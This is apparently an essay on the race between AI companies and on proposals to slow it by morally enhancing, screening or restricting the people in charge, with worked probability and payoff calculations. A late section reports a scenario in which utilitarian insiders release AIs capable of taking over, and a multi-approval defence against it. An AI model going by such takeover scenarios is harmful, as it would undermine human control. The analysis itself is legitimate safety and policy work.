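The delay may also have set Anthropic back less than it seemed. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post on the forum LessWrong, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the time on the later stages of training anyway. Another, Jacob Young, replied that a fake delay after such a public statement would be so outrageous that somebody would blow the whistle. The evaluators embedded in Anthropic could probably settle the question, if their remit covers the training schedule and they are free to publish the answer.

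Mowshowitz makes a different objection, which applies even if everybody is sincere. He argues that Anthropic is drawing other companies into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race towards better safeguards. Amodei hopes to improve the industry through competition. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks even the best safeguards are still far from good enough, so he believes the strategy does more harm than good.

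Amodei rejects stopping altogether as "infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Anthropic had earlier said that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" (quoted second-hand in Downes 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Another LessWrong commenter, RogerDearnaley, defended this position with an example. Suppose a company thinks there is about an 80 per cent chance that things go well if it develops AI quickly itself, and only a 60 per cent chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely, so even a company that cared only about the outcome for humanity would have reason to continue.

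The calculation is more useful if it includes a third possibility, that everyone slows down. If the chance of a good outcome is then 90 per cent, and p is the probability that the others slow down when this company does, slowing down gives 0.9p + 0.6(1 − p) and carrying on gives 0.8. The company should therefore slow down only if p is above two thirds. If it also wants to win for its own sake, as much as it would want another five percentage points of safety, p must be above 83 per cent. Removing that ambition brings the threshold back to two thirds. Caring twice as much about humanity would not lower it further, because that doubles every term in the comparison.

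The company's opinion of its rivals matters more. If it thought things would go well 75 per cent of the time with a rival in the lead, rather than 60 per cent, it would slow down whenever p was above one third.

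## Proposals to change or select the people in charge

A company would have more reason to slow down if it thought that more cooperative or altruistic people ran its rivals. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed improving people's motives with drugs or other treatments, or keeping certain people away from power. How much such a proposal would slow the AI race depends on whom it covers, whether a leader's successor would act the same way, whether rivals can see the change, and how many people can refuse before the scheme fails.

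### Improving everyone

Persson and Savulescu want moral enhancement for everyone because technology keeps increasing the harm one person can do. *Probing the risks of moral enhancement* (Fabiano, 2018) summarises their argument. Most people today could harm a large group, for example through a terrorist attack, but few could save as many lives. Eventually somebody may be able to make worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever, which Persson and Savulescu call "ultimate harm". They argue that further scientific progress does more harm than good until people become morally better.

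In 2008 Persson and Savulescu wrote that safe moral enhancement should be "obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water", because the people who most needed it would be the least inclined to take it. Rakić and Ćirković report in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement* (2016) that Persson and Savulescu have since stopped taking a firm position on compulsion.

A rough calculation shows the appeal of compulsion. If each of eight billion people independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing ultimate harm, somebody will almost certainly cause it. If 90 per cent of people take a drug that makes them harmless, the chance that somebody causes it is still 55 per cent, and it falls below 10 per cent only when nearly 99 per cent take the drug. The true figures would probably be worse, since the people who refused would include the most dangerous ones.

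Rakić and Ćirković want moral enhancement to be voluntary. They see three possible futures: extinction, a totalitarian state that prevents extinction by watching everyone, and a society of people who have chosen to become morally better. They think compulsory enhancement would lead partly to the second, and they regard the loss of freedom as a lesser harm of the same kind as extinction. They claim only that voluntary enhancement might make a catastrophe much less likely. In a later paper, *A Future Political Framework for Moral Enhancement*, Rakić proposes enhancing people unless they opt out. This would probably reach people who never got round to volunteering, but not those determined to stay as they were.

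Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell agree that human morality is unfit for modern dangers, but they think education and better institutions can improve it more safely than biomedical enhancement can. Their best-known example is the abolition of slavery, which required people to extend their concern beyond their own group. Fabiano (2020), in *Technological moral enhancement or traditional moral progress?*, replies that enhancement would help any institutional solution succeed. Treaties on climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics all need large groups to cooperate, and so would an agreement to put safety first in what he calls an arms race to develop powerful AI. He adds that the traditional route can take many lives and a great deal of money. Abolition in the United States took a civil war, and the attempt to bring democracy to Iraq cost more than a trillion dollars and led to hundreds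 of thousands of deaths.

Fabiano is right that better motives and institutions can help each other. In an assurance game, more altruistic rivals need less proof that the other side will restrain itself, so they might accept a treaty with imperfect inspections. His comparison with Iraq is weaker, because it leaves out what it would take to get a hostile government to accept the treatment. He does acknowledge that one rogue nation could undo the whole effort. He says anyone who expects enhancement alone to solve the problem must assume that "everyone will take their moral pills". He thinks Buchanan and Powell need an equally bold assumption, that every society with dangerous technology will be a liberal democracy.

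Fabiano warned in his 2018 thesis that a drug that made individuals more cooperative could increase conflict between groups by strengthening people's loyalty to their own side. An AI race is between groups whose members already cooperate well, so such a drug could speed it up. He suggested aiming for a balanced set of virtues instead of strengthening a single trait.

No safe and effective method of moral enhancement exists yet, and Persson and Savulescu concede that developing one would take major scientific advances. They think it too risky to make people cleverer before making them morally better, but Gordon and Ragonese point out in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that cleverer scientists might be needed to find out how to make people morally better. Gordon and Ragonese would at first offer cognitive enhancement only to researchers working on moral enhancement, after psychological screening.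 Once moral enhancement worked, anyone who wanted cognitive enhancement would have to accept moral enhancement first.

This design is more practical than the others because it gives selfish people a reason to volunteer. But none of these schemes is likely to be ready in time to affect a race between companies that are only months apart.

### How many holdouts a slowdown can survive

The AI race depends on far fewer people than ultimate harm does. Suppose seven developers must all restrain themselves for a slowdown to work, and each does so with probability 0.9. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all seven do is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent.

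| Chance that each developer restrains | Both of two restrain | All of seven restrain | At least six of seven restrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 1% | 6% |
| 70% | 49% | 8% | 33% |
| 90% | 81% | 48% | 85% |
| 99% | 98% | 93% | 99.8% |

If better motives raised each of seven developers' chance of restraint from 50 to 90 per cent, a full slowdown would be about 60 times as likely, but it would still fail slightly more often than not. Missing a single developer would be about as bad, because if six were certain to show restraint and the seventh had a 50 per cent chance, the slowdown would succeed only half the time.

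The last column shows why it would help to design a slowdown that can survive one holdout. If six could safely continue the slowdown while the seventh raced, perhaps because it was far behind, the chance of success would rise from 48 to 85 per cent when each is 90 per cent likely to cooperate.

Real decisions would not be independent. If all seven leaders tended to make the same choice, because they faced the same evidence or had signed the same agreement, the chance of full restraint would be higher, up to 90 per cent. Conditional cooperators would also respond to each other's first decisions, so one holdout could lead the other six to abandon restraint. The 48 per cent is the chance that there is no holdout in the first decision.

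### Treating the leaders

In 1971 Kenneth Clark, the president of the American Psychological Association, proposed requiring world leaders to take drugs to curb their aggression. He wanted to halt humanity's "progress toward self-extinction", according to the Kirkus Reviews review of his later book, *The Pathos of Power*. In an interview published by Columbia University Libraries (2006), Clark confirmed that the requirement would have applied to "all power-controlling leaders and those who aspire to such leadership", so anyone who replaced a leader would already have been treated. He recalled that 90 per cent of the press cuttings about his idea were negative.

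Time's *A Pill for Peace?* objected that the leaders who most needed the drugs would refuse to take them voluntarily, and that making the drugs compulsory would give whoever dispensed them power over the leaders. The article also quoted the psychologist Karl Pribram, who said that the people who fight wars are generally rational, not enraged or insane. If he was right, a drug against aggression would not address the cause of most wars.

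The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1971) raised a different difficulty in a letter to Clark. He had once asked himself what the ideal biological weapon would be, and had decided on a virus that turned the enemy into pacifists. He wrote that a country would resist such an attack "to the death". It would presumably be just as unwilling to pacify its own leaders while its rivals' leaders stayed the same.

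With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the first section, a pill that raised a leader's altruism weight from 0 to 0.7 would be just enough to make the leader hold back no matter what the rival does. Deciding whether to give a leader the pill would then be the same prisoner's dilemma as deciding whether to race, so two selfish boards would both withhold the pill.

With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, where fear is the main motive for racing, a company loses nothing by being the only one to use the pill. But the companies gain only if both leaders take it and each believes that the other did. The leaders would need some way to prove they had taken it, because a leader who took a placebo could make the same promises.

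More recently, McConnell's *Parliament Psychedelic* suggests that politicians should have to take psychedelic drugs if the drugs prove to be safe and effective moral enhancers, much as some governments required health workers to have Covid vaccines. In one double-blind trial, volunteers who took psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, reported lasting improvements in their attitudes and behaviour, and their friends and families noticed more patience and compassion. This is some evidence of a change in character, though it doesn't show how a minister would behave towards a rival power.

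McConnell considers the objection that a government with a strong sense of human connection might underestimate foreign threats. He answers that a drug that caused this would not be a good moral enhancer. His answer is true by definition, but it leaves open whether any real drug would avoid the problem.

The best argument for starting with politicians is that they can change the incentives. McConnell notes that institutions limit how much good a better-motivated public can do, whereas a better-motivated government could redesign them. A kinder legislature could pass a law that slowed down all the companies in the country, which is more than a kinder chief executive could do at one company. Harrison Ainsworth, a reader who commented on the article, thought that even this overstated what feelings can do. He wrote that sentiment doesn't get food grown and distributed across borders. That takes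 a system of organisation, and people who care more still have to work out which system to build.

Conan (2020), in *Frequently overlooked realistic moral bioenhancement interventions*, proposes weak electrical stimulation of the brain and supplements of lithium and omega-3, all of which already exist. He would require such treatment as a condition of employment for police officers and political leaders. Cook (2025), in *Who needs 'moral bioenhancement' most?*, quotes him as saying that treating leaders might be the best possible use of moral bioenhancement, because power erodes good traits. If he is right about power, choosing good people is not enough, because they may get worse once they have the job.

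### Keeping the worst people out

Selecting leaders does not require anyone to take a drug. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, want to keep malevolent people out of powerful positions, and name heads of government and chief executives in particular. By malevolent, they mean people with clearly high levels of at least some of four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

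- Machiavellianism is the habit of manipulating others for one's own ends, with little regard for morality.
- Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance and a great need for admiration.
- Psychopathy combines boldness and impulsiveness with a lack of empathy or guilt.
- Sadism is taking pleasure in other people's suffering.

Everybody has these traits to some degree, and people high in one tend to be high in the others. Althaus and Baumann think that malevolent people seek power more often and may be better at getting it. If such people ran an AI project, they would be more likely to ignore warning signs and skip precautions, and more willing to make threats in a conflict. Althaus and Baumann cite a study that found that US presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. They admit that the evidence connecting malevolent leaders to wider dangers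 is fairly weak. For example, historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm.

Malevolence is difficult to detect because most existing tests are interviews or questionnaires, in which a clever candidate can lie. Althaus and Baumann suggest investigating candidates' pasts, as governments do before granting security clearances, and asking former colleagues, though the candidate may have charmed or bribed them. Brain scans might be harder to cheat, but researchers would have to calibrate them on people with a diagnosis, many of them prisoners, who probably differ from the disciplined and successful people the tests are meant to catch. Medical Xpress (2021) similarly proposed that governments employ psychologists to assess potential leaders. Its author also doubted personality tests and suggested looking for childhood signs such as callousness and cruelty.

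Some critics doubt that psychopaths are a distinct type of person. Cooperman (2026), in *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?*, discusses the work of Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, who challenges the idea of the psychopath. Althaus and Baumann treat the traits as matters of degree, so they don't need a distinct type, but they do need tests that predict how people will use power. They also warn that governments could falsely label their opponents as psychopaths. In *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement*, Robert Sparrow worries that if science could identify some people as reliably more moral than others, those people would seem to have a claim to more political power, and that even a bogus science of this kind could help authoritarians.

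Even a mediocre test for malevolence could reduce the number of leaders who don't restrain themselves. Suppose that 5 per cent of the candidates to lead an AI company are malevolent and never restrain themselves, and that the others do so with probability 0.9. Without screening, the chance that all leaders in a group of seven restrain themselves is 33 per cent. A test that detects 80 per cent of malevolent candidates but wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the others would raise that chance to 44 per cent, although about 70 per cent of the candidates it rejects would not be malevolent. A perfect test would raise it only to 48 per cent, because each leader who is not malevolent still has a 10 per cent chance of failing to show restraint.

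Althaus and Baumann similarly write that many of the world's biggest problems come mostly from incompetence, irrationality, indifference and a collective inability to escape bad equilibria. On their account, screening deals with only a small part of what drives a race.

Screening would probably cover successors too, since each new leader would have to pass the same test. But a board that wants to race could still choose someone who passes the test but would race. If 90 per cent of those who pass would choose not to race, and the board interviews ten, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of the ten would race. The board then only has to identify that candidate. Raising the average quality of candidates therefore does little if owners and investors look for the few who would race.

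The business school IMD noted in an article about AI that dark traits can help an ordinary technology company, since a boss who takes big risks may persuade people to invest in an unproven product. Althaus and Baumann give this as one reason so few organisations test for such traits. A company that screened its leaders when its rivals did not might lose money, so the companies most in need of screening would be the least likely to adopt it.

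A government could make screening compulsory, and credible public results could help rivals trust each other. Althaus and Baumann hope that reliable tests would make it common knowledge who had good intentions. But rival governments are unlikely to trust each other's psychologists. Also, a government that could force the head of every AI company to take a test could impose safety standards on the companies, and those would bind a malevolent leader whom the tests had missed.

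### Limiting the influence of utilitarians

Althaus and Baumann worry about leaders who care too little about others, while the AI Frontiers essay *Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026) warns about AI company staff whose concern extends too far. It criticises total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise the sum of happiness minus suffering across all beings that can feel. If AIs could be happy, and got more happiness than humans out of the same resources, the theory could imply that AIs should get almost everything. The essay cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that considers a compromise in which such AIs would get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent.

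The essay imagines a public vote to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in control. Utilitarian staff at AI companies who believed these limits would deprive future AIs of an enormous amount of happiness might release AIs capable of taking over, and accept some risk of human extinction. As evidence, the essay cites the many people at these companies with roots in effective altruism, a movement with utilitarian leanings. It also quotes an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AIs would be morally superior.

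This evidence is thin. Critch's figure is one person's estimate, and belonging to a movement doesn't show what someone would do in a crisis. The essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. It also quotes the researcher Tom Davidson, who wrote that human takeover might be worse than AI takeover, but acknowledges that he was comparing AI with a single human dictator, not with democracy.

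The worry is still real, and some writers accept the conclusion. Rakić and Ćirković expect that morally enhanced "post-persons" would be unlikely to harm ordinary people. But they argue that if post-persons did judge it right to wipe out ordinary people, that judgement would be morally better than ordinary people's wish to survive. Anyone who proposes to improve morality has to decide whose interests count, and AI Frontiers would give a very different answer from Rakić and Ćirković.

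Such beliefs could also affect the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a team values it at v, because happy AIs might survive it, the team behaves as if its enmity were e/(1 − v). Suppose a trailing team has an enmity of 0.3 and is behind by 0.3, so the leader can take full precautions. If the trailing team thinks a disaster would be half as good as a safe AI, its effective enmity doubles to 0.6, and the leader has to cut its safety from 1 to 0.5 to stay ahead.

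But impartial people should also care less about who wins. If the same team started with an enmity of 0.1, its view of disaster would raise that only to 0.2, and the leader could still take full precautions. The essay prefers a theory called Eigenism, which weights concern for others by how closely connected they are. This protects humans against AIs, but it could also make leaders care less about foreign rivals, and such partial loyalties make races worse.

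Utilitarians can also reply that their theory gives them a strong reason to go slowly. If a good future could last a billion years, a ten-year delay would shorten it by only a hundred-millionth, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of losing that future would justify the delay. This should reassure people who fear a disaster that leaves nothing of value behind, but it doesn't address the case where humans die out and happy AIs carry on, which a total utilitarian might not count as a disaster.

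The essay proposes that the US government block the influence of utilitarian "insider threats" once AI can do most AI research by itself. This would not affect Chinese developers, since it would apply only in the United States. Anyone brought in to replace the insiders would face the same rivals and investors, so the race would continue. According to the essay, effective altruists hold leading positions in alignment work at several companies, so the people removed might include many of those who now work on safety.

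People can also hide their beliefs. The essay reports that an xAI employee announced he was no longer at the company because of his posts about AI philosophy, and suggests that others who share such views may keep quiet. A single hidden insider with enough access could carry out the release the essay warns about. Requiring several people to approve any release would protect against such an insider, as well as against thieves, spies and careless people, without anyone having to judge their philosophy.

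### When one person's restraint is enough

One leader's character matters much more when no rival is close behind. Suppose a change of motives raises a leader's chance of restraint from 50 to 90 per cent. If the leader has no rivals, the chance that development slows down rises by 40 percentage points. If six others must also restrain themselves, and each has a 90 per cent chance of doing so, it rises by 21 points. If each has a 50 per cent chance, it rises by 0.6 points.

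In Armstrong and colleagues' model, even selfish leaders take full precautions when they are far ahead, so good motives are not always necessary. But motives matter when most of the harm would fall on outsiders. Suppose the leading company would lose 10 by delaying, and the delay would prevent expected losses of 4 to the company and 100 to the public. A selfish leader would not delay. A leader who gave the public's losses just over 6% as much weight as the company's would, since 4 + 0.06 × 100 is 10. Very few people give others' losses less weight than that when they can prevent the harm by themselves.

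Political power can be concentrated in the same way. Althaus and Baumann point out that Nikita Khrushchev and Mikhail Gorbachev did far less harm than Stalin, although all three led the same state and broadly shared an ideology. Some methods of training advanced AI rely on human feedback to shape the system's aims, which could also give one person or a small group great influence. Althaus and Baumann think it extremely valuable to ensure that these people are not malevolent.

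Concentrated power also makes choosing a bad leader more dangerous. Someone like Stalin with a decisive lead in AI might rule permanently because no rival could stop him. The case for screening is therefore strongest where one person has the most power, but that person is also best placed to refuse it.

The leader must also be able to stay in the job. If a chief executive has a 90 per cent chance of restraining the company, but the owners would respond half the time by appointing someone who resumes at full speed, the chance that the restraint lasts is 45 per cent. Owners could reduce this risk by making the leader harder to dismiss, but that would also protect a reckless leader.
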